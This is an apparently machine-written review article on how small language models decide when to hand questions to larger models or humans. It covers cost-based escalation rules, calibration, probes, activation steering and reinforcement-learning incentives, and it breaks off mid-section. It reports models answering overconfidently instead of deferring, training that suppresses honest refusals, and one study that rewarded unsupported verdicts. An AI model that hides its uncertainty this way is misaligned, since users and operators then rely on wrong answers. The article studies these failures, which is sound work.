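# Prompted deferral in small language models: why it escalates too rarely, and how it compares with learned routing

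## What does it mean for a small model to escalate, and when should it?

Prompted deferral divides work between two language models. A small model, which is cheap to run, receives every question, and its instructions tell it to withhold its answer when it is unsure. A withheld answer sends the question to a large model, which costs more and is right more often. Engineers call this handover escalation or deferral; the recipient can also be a person. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) points out that on many tasks fairly small models answer most queries correctly, so sending everything to the biggest model available wastes money. The saving is only worth having if the small model gets the questions it keeps right, or if the large model would have got them wrong too.

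Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give an example of a rare fact that causes trouble: which US television station first broadcast the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Suppose a small model answers with the name of a station in Seattle. The system can return that answer to the user, or it can escalate by discarding the answer and putting the question to the large model, which starts from scratch. Escalating means paying for both models and making the user wait longer, so the system needs a way to choose which questions to escalate.

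### What can trigger the handover

The small model's own output can determine whether a question escalates. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest version, called prompted self-abstention. The small model is prompted not to answer when it is unsure, and any question it leaves unanswered goes to the large model. If it does answer, the question stays with it, even if the answer is wrong. This method requires no training and no access to the model's internals.

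Alternatively, the small model answers as usual, and a rule outside the model escalates the question if the answer's confidence score falls below a threshold. For multiple-choice questions, Zellinger and colleagues use the highest probability that the model gave to any of the answer letters. For free text, they then ask the model whether its proposed answer is correct and use the probability of a "yes". Both scores are token probabilities, but the rule can also use a verbalised confidence, which is a level of certainty that the model states in its output. With a score of 0.62 for the Seattle station and a threshold of 0.75, the rule would escalate the television question.

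A learned router, a component trained to decide when to escalate, can also make the decision. Some routers use only the text of the question. Others use the small model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, which gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question, and fits a probe at each layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses one such vector to predict whether the model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests. The probe scores 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1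 is perfect, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that uses only prompt length. A good probe shows that the hidden states contain the information but, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes, not whether the model uses it to produce its answer. The Capability Head, the learned router that Ghasemabadi and colleagues compare with prompted self-abstention, instead reads the hidden states of the tokens that the small model generates.

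Systems also differ in when they escalate. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" only for a single choice of model based on the query, and "cascading" for running the small model first and escalating when its response looks inadequate. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a handover partway through the small model's answer. Prompted self-abstention is a cascade because the small model has to run before it can decline, whereas a probe can work before, during or after generation.

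*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) classifies systems that may refuse to predict by how the rejector relates to the predictor. A separated rejector filters inputs and shares no information with the predictor, like a router that reads only the question. A dependent rejector examines the predictor's output or properties, as confidence thresholds and probes do. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, with refusal as one more possible output. Prompted self-abstention looks integrated because the prompt adds refusal as an output, but it lacks the joint training for the task that Hendrickx and colleagues see as the main benefit of integration.

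### The escalation rule

Whatever triggers escalation, whether the small model should escalate depends on the expected loss from each choice. Let p be the chance that the small model's answer to a question is right, and q the chance that the large model's would be. Let W be the loss from a wrong final answer and L the loss from escalating, which may be the large model's fee, the delay or a person's time. Right answers carry no loss. The small model has already run either way, so the expense of running it doesn't affect the comparison.

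Answering locally costs (1 − p)W on average. Escalating costs L + (1 − q)W, because the operator pays L for certain and the large model may still be wrong. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

L + (1 − q)W < (1 − p)W.

Subtracting (1 − q)W from both sides leaves L < (q − p)W, and dividing by W gives the rule:

escalate when q − p > L/W.

The left side is the accuracy gained on this question, and the right side is the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for a two-model cascade, with the cost of an error fixed at 1. Shaikh derives the same condition for a junior and a senior language model once the junior has finished its answer.

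If the question goes to a human who is never wrong, q equals 1 and the rule becomes p < 1 − L/W. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this threshold and defines the human's judgement as the correct answer. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, L/W is 0.25. The threshold is then 0.75 for an infallible human and 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 for a large model that is right 80% of the time.

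If the Seattle answer has a 60% chance of being right, keeping it gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 4L = 1.6L. Sending it to the infallible human reduces the expected loss to L, but sending it to the large model raises it to L + 0.2 × 4L = 1.8L. Because 60% falls between the two thresholds, the small model should escalate the answer to the human but not to the large model.

Escalating can be the wrong choice even when p is low. If the small model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and the large model has a 30% chance, the gain of 0.2 is less than the 0.25 needed to justify escalating. But the small model's answer would still be wrong nine times in ten, so Zellinger and colleagues let their cascades decline to answer when confidence is even lower than the level that triggers escalation. On average across six benchmarks, letting the smaller models abstain before the more expensive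 ones ran cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while raising abstention by 4.1%.

A threshold on the small model's confidence ignores q. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this does no harm when sorting questions by p puts them in the same order as sorting them by p − q. This condition holds if the large model is equally reliable on every question. It may not hold if the large model is a specialist, strong on some subjects and weak on others, or if the dataset has many mislabelled questions, on which both models do no better than chance and escalation does not help. Zellinger and colleagues also observe that small and large language models tend to fail on the same questions. The questions on which the small model is weakest therefore need not be the ones on which the large model helps most.

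Operators often cannot quantify how bad an error is, but they can cap the escalation rate and escalate the questions with the largest q − p until they reach the cap. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every such cap corresponds to some value of L/W. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that abstain without passing the question to anyone. Whether the operator sets a penalty for refusing, a target error rate or a target share of questions answered, the resulting strategy is a cut-off on expected error.

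Under-escalation means passing on fewer questions than the rule justifies, and over-escalation means passing on more. A low escalation rate is not in itself a fault. For example, suppose that W = 4L and that the large model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. The small model has a 95% chance on 70 of them and a 20% chance on the other 30, so the rule is to escalate those 30. If the small model escalates only three of them, each of the 27 missed escalations raises the expected cost by 0.7 × 4L − L = 1.8L, or 48.6L in total. If the batch had contained only three hard questions, escalating just those three would have been correct.

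Nobody observes p for a single question. A test records only whether each model was right, so a tester who has the answers can count the questions that the small model got wrong and the large model got right. Escalating those questions would have corrected an error. Ghasemabadi and colleagues describe "severe under-escalation" because their prompted small model missed most of the corrections the large model could have made.

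### Calibration and discrimination

Since p is hidden, every trigger relies on a proxy for it, which can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. If it is good, 60% of answers with confidence 0.6 are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its standard measure is AUROC, used above for the programming probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence.

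Take ten invented questions, of which the small model gets six right and four wrong. An inflated score gives the right answers 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, and the wrong ones 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. A constant score, an example from Yona and colleagues, gives every answer 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell any answer from any other. With W = 4L and an infallible human on the receiving end, the results are these:

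| Score | AUROC | Average confidence (true accuracy 0.60) | Threshold | Escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.75 | none | 16L |
| Inflated | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.92 | the 4 wrong answers | 4L |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | all 10 | 10L |

At the theoretically correct threshold of 0.75, the perfectly ranked score triggers no escalations, so four errors get through. Raising the threshold to 0.92 fixes this completely. No threshold can fix the constant score, because it always escalates either everything or nothing.

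Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by an equal amount, and considers ranking less useful in deployment than calibrated confidences. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first. For escalation, the choice depends largely on who can adjust the threshold. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples can adjust it until the escalation rate is right, and then only the order of the scores matters, as the proofs of Franc and colleagues also imply. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly uses AUROC because self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale. Prompted self-abstention has no adjustable threshold. The level of confidence that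 counts as "unsure" is implicit in the model's behaviour, and if that level is far too low, good ranking inside the model does not help.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias in estimating p. If a system overestimates p by 0.20 and applies the threshold of 0.75, it escalates only when the true p is below 0.55. It therefore keeps questions with a true p between 0.55 and 0.75 local when it should escalate them. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the system overestimates or underestimates p.

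Poor discrimination is harder to repair. In the literature that Yona and colleagues review, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. In a cascade, the large model would answer those questions instead, so each discarded correct answer would mean an unnecessary escalation.

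The worst cases are wrong answers that look like right ones. Shaikh simulated a cascade in which 30% of the small model's failures produced the same signals as its successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%, because the cascade did not escalate those failures. These percentages come from an artificial simulation and should not be applied to real models, but the same limit applies to them, since no threshold can separate out errors whose scores fall among those of correct answers.

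### From rejected characters to deferred questions

This reasoning is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of which were ambiguous because of worn type and electrical noise. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and sought the system with the lowest expected risk, or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. The resulting rule is to refuse whenever the expected loss from the best guess exceeds the loss from refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the loss from a refusal is 0.2 times the loss from an error, the system answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8, which is again 1 − L/W.

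Later work on selective prediction described such systems by the share of cases they answer, called coverage, and their error rate on those cases. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that this kind of work, known as rejection learning, ignores the experts who will eventually decide the rejected cases. Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, adds q to the rule to account for the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a general treatment in 2020. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that Mozannar and Sontag's optimal rule is the case in which escalation is free, so a question goes to the expert whenever q exceeds p.

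Computer vision systems had meanwhile been using cascades, in which fast classifiers rejected the obvious negatives and passed the rest to slower ones. Shaikh credits FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, with bringing learned cascades to language models. It queries models in order of rising cost and stops when a trained scorer rates an answer above a set threshold. As with Chow's character reader, an engineer can inspect and change both the score and the threshold. Prompted self-abstention leaves the small model to estimate p and q and to weigh L against W, and an instruction not to answer when unsure provides neither the estimates nor the weighting.

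## How often does a small model defer when told to do so if unsure?

In the best-documented test, the small model almost never deferred. Ghasemabadi and colleagues ran the test as a baseline for their learned router and called it prompt-level self-switching. The small model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. It ran without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Any question it left unanswered went to Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family, with thinking mode on.

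The researchers used two benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro and MMLU-Pro. In each of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro items, the model has to locate one interface element, such as a button, in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, of which they used 1,000.

| | ScreenSpot-Pro | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,581 | 1,000 |
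| Items the small model deferred | 4 (0.25%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| Score, small model alone | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Score, large model alone | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Score, prompted self-abstention | 0.4719 | 0.7030 |
| Score, learned router | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The small model deferred on only about one in 400 ScreenSpot-Pro items, although it gets more than half of them wrong when working alone. On MMLU-Pro, it deferred on fewer than 3% of questions, although it gets 29% wrong. The prompted system therefore scored about the same as the small model alone.

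The learned router, which decides from the small model's hidden states, recovered 17 of the 18 points between the two models on ScreenSpot-Pro and seven of the nine on MMLU-Pro. It also escalated far more. Its large-model calls cost 60% of what sending every question would have cost on ScreenSpot-Pro, and 39% on MMLU-Pro. Some of its lead comes from escalating more often, so these scores don't establish that it is better at choosing which questions to escalate.

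### How many errors the deferrals could have fixed

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the small model gets about 838 items wrong, and the large model gets about 285 more items right (0.18 × 1,581). This is a net gain, because the large model also fails on some items that the small model gets right. Handing over would therefore have corrected at least 285 of the small model's errors. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives about 290 errors and at least 90 possible corrections.

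Even if every deferral was on an item the small model would have got wrong, its four deferrals on ScreenSpot-Pro could catch only 0.5% of its errors, and its 28 on MMLU-Pro only 10%. It must have missed at least 281 corrections on ScreenSpot-Pro and 62 on MMLU-Pro. The published scores have only two decimals, so the 285 could be anywhere from about 269 to 300 and the 90 from 80 to 100, but this doesn't affect the argument.

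If all four deferrals on ScreenSpot-Pro had corrected wrong answers, the score would have risen only from 0.47 to about 0.4725. On MMLU-Pro, 28 corrections would have raised it from 0.71 to 0.738, still short of the router's 0.78. The model deferred too few questions to close the gap, however well it chose them.

Whether a small model defers too rarely also depends on cost. Ghasemabadi and colleagues estimate that running the large model on every item costs $7.59 for ScreenSpot-Pro, or about half a cent per item, and $5.85 for the MMLU-Pro questions. If an operator sent everything to the large model instead of relying on the small model's deferrals, each additional right answer would cost $7.59 / 285 = 2.7 cents on ScreenSpot-Pro and $5.85 / 90 = 6.5 cents on MMLU-Pro. An operator who values a right answer at more than 7 cents would therefore do better to use only the large model. These estimates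 cover only the fee for the large model's tokens, so an operator who also cares about delay would have to value a right answer more highly to justify the switch.

### What the scores are too noisy to show

On MMLU-Pro, the prompted system scored 0.7030 and the small model alone scored 0.71, a gap too small to show whether deferring did any harm. On 1,000 questions, 0.7030 means 703 right answers and 0.71 could stand for anything from 705 to 714, so the two runs differ by between 2 and 11 questions. The standard error of a score of 0.71 is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 14 questions, which is roughly how much the score would typically change with a fresh sample of similar questions.

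If both runs used the same 1,000 questions, much of that variation cancels out, but the runs can still differ. A model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time, and any change to the prompt can change a close decision. The main results of Ghasemabadi and colleagues show how large such differences can be. They pair Qwen3.5-27B with two different small models on MMLU-Pro, and its score working alone is 0.80 in one case and 0.78 in the other, a difference of about 20 questions. Even if the lower score is right, the large model could still have corrected at least 70 of the small model's answers.

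The deferral rates are much more certain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.07% to 0.65% for ScreenSpot-Pro and about 1.9% to 4.0% for MMLU-Pro, so the rates would very probably stay low on more questions of the same kind with the same prompt.

The test measures how often the small model defers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model defers the right questions. Ghasemabadi and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 deferred MMLU-Pro questions the small model would have got wrong, and the score of 0.7030 is too noisy to work it out. The number would be about eight if the model had picked questions at random and 28 if it had picked perfectly.

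### Deciding when to search the web

Ghasemabadi and colleagues also tested whether models recognise when they need to search the web. They gave five models a search tool and let each decide when to use it while answering TriviaQA, a collection of factual quiz questions. They then compared those decisions with the ones their learned router made for the same models.

They report the number of searches, the precision of those searches and the number of needed searches that each model missed. By their count, Qwen3-VL-4B searched 67 times and missed 708 needed searches, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B searched 22 times and missed 328. But "missed" appears to cover every wrong answer, including those the model gave after searching and those that no search would have fixed. In every row of the results, the number missed equals 1,000 minus the number of right answers. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.292, for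 example, and 1,000 − 292 = 708.

Precision can be decoded in a similar way. Of Qwen3-VL-4B's 67 searches, 91% makes 61, and its score with search is 0.061 higher than its score without. The same match holds for the other four models, so a precise search seems to be one that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The results can then be restated as the share of each model's unaided errors that it fixed by searching, per 1,000 questions:

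| Model | Wrong without search | Searches | Errors fixed by searching | Still wrong ("missed") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 769 | 67 | 61 (8%) | 708 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 344 | 22 | 16 (5%) | 328 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 407 | 39 | 31 (8%) | 376 |
| Gemma-4B | 573 | 608 | 435 (76%) | 138 |
| Gemma-4B, thinking mode | 553 | 457 | 364 (66%) | 189 |

The loose definition of "missed" hardly matters for the three Qwen models. Only six of Qwen3-VL-4B's searches failed to correct an answer, so at least 702 of its 708 wrong answers were on questions it never looked up. Searching could have corrected most of those. When the learned router decided which questions to look up, the model searched 518 times and its wrong answers fell to 244.

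For Google's Gemma-4B, the definition of a missed search matters a great deal. The model made 173 searches that corrected nothing and had 138 remaining errors, so it may have searched on every question it still got wrong, in which case it missed no searches. Its total of 608 searches is about right, since it was wrong on 573 questions without help. Qwen3-VL-4B made 67 searches.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3-VL-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-4B but fixed a smaller share of its errors. Gemma-4B is one of the smallest models in the test and fixed the largest share. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model in the self-switching test, searched on 3.9% of the TriviaQA questions, close to the 2.8% of MMLU-Pro questions it deferred.

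Searching differs slightly from deferring, because the same model reads the search results and writes the answer. Ghasemabadi and colleagues also don't mention any instruction to search when unsure. The TriviaQA results are therefore stronger evidence of how readily these models seek help by default than of how they respond when told to seek it.

### How far one instruction can be generalised

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested their router on seven pairs of models and six benchmarks, but tested prompted self-abstention on only one pair and two benchmarks. That pair came from the Qwen family, whose models rarely searched on TriviaQA. A Gemma model might have deferred far more often.

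They also used a single instruction, which they paraphrase rather than quote, and didn't test whether other phrasings changed the rate. It is unclear whether the prompt told the small model that a stronger one would take over. If it did not, withholding an answer would have looked like leaving the question blank, which is worse than passing it on. They don't specify how unsure the model had to be, or mention any penalty for a wrong answer.

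In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions when their confidence was below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o barely worked with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. A rate near zero can therefore result from the wording of one sentence in the prompt, and Ghasemabadi and colleagues' test can't rule that out.

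### Other tests of prompted deferral

In the closest parallel, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between Self-Solve and Delegate (to a stronger system) before attempting a question. The prompt openly offers delegation as an alternative to answering, which removes one doubt about the self-switching test. Every model still chose Self-Solve more often than its accuracy justified, and some almost never delegated.

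To judge the choices, Yang and colleagues let each model attempt every question five times and counted a maths question as within its ability if at least one attempt was right. They scored how well the choices matched that ability using macro-F1, which weights the two options equally and has a maximum of 1. Before any training, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on maths. A retrained version of Qwen3-4B could solve about 82% of the maths questions. A model with that ability would score 0.45 by always choosing Self-Solve, compared with the untrained Qwen3-4B's 0.51. Two models from the OLMo2 family did better on maths, at 0.67 and 0.74, but scored close to 0.55 on science.

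*DiSRouter* (2025) prompted untrained Qwen2.5 models to either answer a question or reject it. The share of questions they answered was unstable, and their rejections were largely random. This failure differs from the one in the self-switching test. A model that rejects at random can reach any escalation rate and still do no better than random routing.

Specifying a confidence threshold doesn't reliably help either. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, told four code-writing models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident, but the models still wrote incorrect programs. Their pass rates across three benchmarks ranged from 6.5% to 78%, so a model that judged its own chances accurately would often have declined. The finding is qualitative and doesn't include a deferral rate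 to compare with the 0.25% and 2.8%.

Commercial models show a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation describes a feature that lets a cheaper Claude model consult a stronger one mid-task. It warns that the cheaper model tends to ask too rarely in some domains, particularly coding, unless the developer's instructions push it to. In Anthropic's internal tests, a short reminder to Claude Haiku 4.5 models that had not yet asked for advice raised the share of tasks they completed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder did not measurably change the pass rates of the mid-sized Sonnet models and slightly lowered those of the larger Opus models, which usually ask about as often as they should. The cheaper model still finishes the task itself after receiving advice, so asking is a smaller step than handing over the question.

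Other prompted models defer too often. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen3-8B to coordinate other models while keeping costs low, and it called GPT-5 in 73% of cases. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) found seven open-weight models that kept consulting an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose tests include Qwen3.5-9B, found that escalation varies widely even within a model family and has no link to size. An operator therefore can't infer one small model's deferral rate from another's, and has to measure it with the prompt the system will use.

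## Why does a model that is unsure still answer?

A model that rarely defers may be overconfident in its answers, or it may judge them accurately and still answer when its confidence is low. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish these two faults in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In their account, the model forms an answer and an internal confidence in it, then abstains if that confidence is below a threshold.

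Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and deferring is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 75%. An overconfident model that estimates the chance at 90% will answer. So will a model that correctly estimates it at 50% but defers only below 40%. An operator who sees only that the model answered can't tell which fault it has, and it may have both. An instruction that raised the threshold to 85% would make the second model defer, but the overconfident model would still answer because its estimate is above 85%.

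### Finding a threshold that nobody set

Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, into multiple choice with four options. Each model first answered with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. These token probabilities were much too high, so the researchers used a separate 1,000 questions to rescale them until they roughly matched the model's accuracy. The models then saw the original questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry."

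To find each model's threshold, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

chance of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

σ turns any number into a probability. Confidence is the rescaled probability from the run without an abstain option. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. Fitting finds the coefficients β₀, β₁ and β₂ that best reproduce which questions the model abstained on.

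Because σ(0) = 0.5, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in the brackets is zero. Solving for confidence at that point gives the implicit threshold:

implicit threshold = −(β₀ + β₂ × difficulty) / β₁.

For Gemma 3 27B, the coefficients are β₀ = 2.692, β₁ = −5.575 and β₂ = −0.837, and the average difficulty is 0.66. The threshold is therefore (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575 = 0.384, or about 38%. The switch from abstaining to answering is gradual. The coefficients imply that Gemma has a 61% chance of abstaining when its confidence is 30%, 23% at 60% and 9% at 80%. If an operator needed a threshold of 75%, Gemma would answer most of the questions it should have passed on.

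| Model | Accuracy with no abstain option | Share abstained | Accuracy on questions it answered | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |

The figure for GPT-4o depends on which predictors the regression includes. When confidence is the only predictor, the coefficients are 2.746 and −4.871, which put the threshold at 2.746 / 4.871 = 56%, still well above Gemma's.

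Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but dropped it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. A regression can't locate a threshold that a model almost never falls below. The method therefore works worst on the models that under-escalate most, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which deferred four times on ScreenSpot-Pro.

A low implicit threshold doesn't rule out inflated confidence either, because the regression uses confidence that the researchers have corrected, and the model has no access to that correction. Suppose a model sensibly answers only when its own confidence is at least 75%, but that confidence is inflated, so at 75% it is right only 38% of the time. Its implicit threshold would be 38%, the same as Gemma's. However, DeepSeek's results suggest that inflated token probabilities aren't the whole explanation, since its raw probabilities needed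 by far the strongest correction of the four models, yet it abstained the most.

These results are correlational. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. But the regression with confidence alone left most of the variation unexplained, with a fit of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pushing confidence up and down

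Confidence and abstention could be correlated without one causing the other, so Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation by altering Gemma's hidden states as it processed each question, a technique called activation steering. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions on which Gemma had been right and had given its answer a much higher probability than the abstain option, then did the same for 25 on which it had been right by a narrow margin. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a vector that points towards higher confidence. They then added this vector or its opposite to Gemma's hidden states, one layer at a time, on 500 other questions. Each addition was at most about 6% of the size of the hidden state.

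Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%, averaged over the 11 layers where steering worked best. Because the researchers changed the hidden states directly, these results are causal evidence that something in those states controls how often Gemma abstains.

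The additional abstentions did not reliably fall on questions Gemma would have got wrong. When it abstained on two-thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right, compared with 53.7% when it abstained on only 7%. If its overall accuracy on these questions was near the 55% in the table, it would have correctly answered about half of the questions it abstained on in the first case.

The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, to estimate how the steering worked. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence. This suggests that steering acts mainly on confidence and much less on the threshold for abstaining.

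But the two routes are hard to separate. The analysis measures the confidence shift as the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstain option. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so the same gap determined whether it abstained. If the vector had only made the abstain option less likely, without affecting how sure Gemma was of its answer, this measure would still have shown a shift in confidence. The 67% is therefore weaker evidence than the large swing in abstention.

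### What the hidden states contain

If Gemma's abstentions depend on internal confidence, its hidden states should contain that confidence before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at the colon after the word "Answer", using runs with no abstain option. The probes explained 58% of the variation in Gemma's rescaled token probability and 39% of the variation in its verbalised confidence, which the researchers had obtained by showing Gemma its own answer and asking how likely it was to be right. Adding either measure of confidence to the hidden states barely improved the probes' predictions of the other. The hidden states therefore held more information about confidence than either measure did.

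A linear probe trained to predict whether the answer was right did little better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the rescaled token probability. An operator who replaced a threshold on token probability with this probe would gain nothing on these questions. Results vary greatly by task, and the programming probe reached an AUROC of 0.881.

Verbalised confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models. Yet for each model, it helped predict which questions the model abstained on, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. A model can therefore base its abstentions partly on a signal that barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

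None of the models in these experiments is small. Gemma 3 27B, the only one whose hidden states the researchers examined or altered, has three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B. A small model's deferrals may depend on its confidence in the same way, but that is conjecture.

### Training that rewards guessing

Small models provide more direct evidence about why a threshold might be low or confidence inflated. Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the responses that earn a high reward. For maths and code, a correct answer usually earns 1 and anything else earns 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of the method.

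Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of r, "I don't know" receives b, and a wrong answer receives nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of pr, so the model has an incentive to answer whenever p > b/r. If "I don't know" also receives nothing, this threshold is zero, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

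In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this comparison by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths, with a guaranteed reward for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. They predicted that it would keep answering if pr was greater than b, with p measured before training, and it did in every run where that condition held. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, the model ended up answering no more than 20% of new problems. This intervention shows that the reward can determine whether a small model answers at all. It doesn't show that the model learns to abstain on the right problems, because the outcome they measured was the share of problems answered.

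Training of this kind can change what a model does without removing what it knows. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a statement follows from a set of rules. They deliberately rewarded one verdict even when the model gave no valid proof, and in some runs the model came to give that verdict almost every time. A probe fitted before this training could still recover the true answer from the model's hidden states.

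Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the ordinary reward affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on maths problems that can't be solved from the information given. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of these problems before training and 8% afterwards. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the trained model refused 85%.

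The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely responded to the same change and refused only 4%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers, especially in larger models.

Unanswerable problems are an imperfect stand-in for the questions a small model should escalate. To recognise that a solvable problem is too hard, a model must judge its own ability, which it doesn't need to do to notice that a number is missing. Even in the improved training, Shi and colleagues gave no reward for refusing a solvable problem, however unlikely the model was to solve it. The drop from 30% to 8% shows that rewarding only correct answers can suppress refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model. Such training plausibly also suppresses deferral on hard but solvable questions, but their experiment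 didn't test this.

### When the model doesn't control the threshold

One way to isolate the effect of inflated confidence is to set the escalation threshold outside the model. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small model state its confidence in each answer. A fixed rule escalated the question if that confidence was below the large model's average accuracy. Because the small model did not choose the threshold, only its stated confidence could cause under-escalation.

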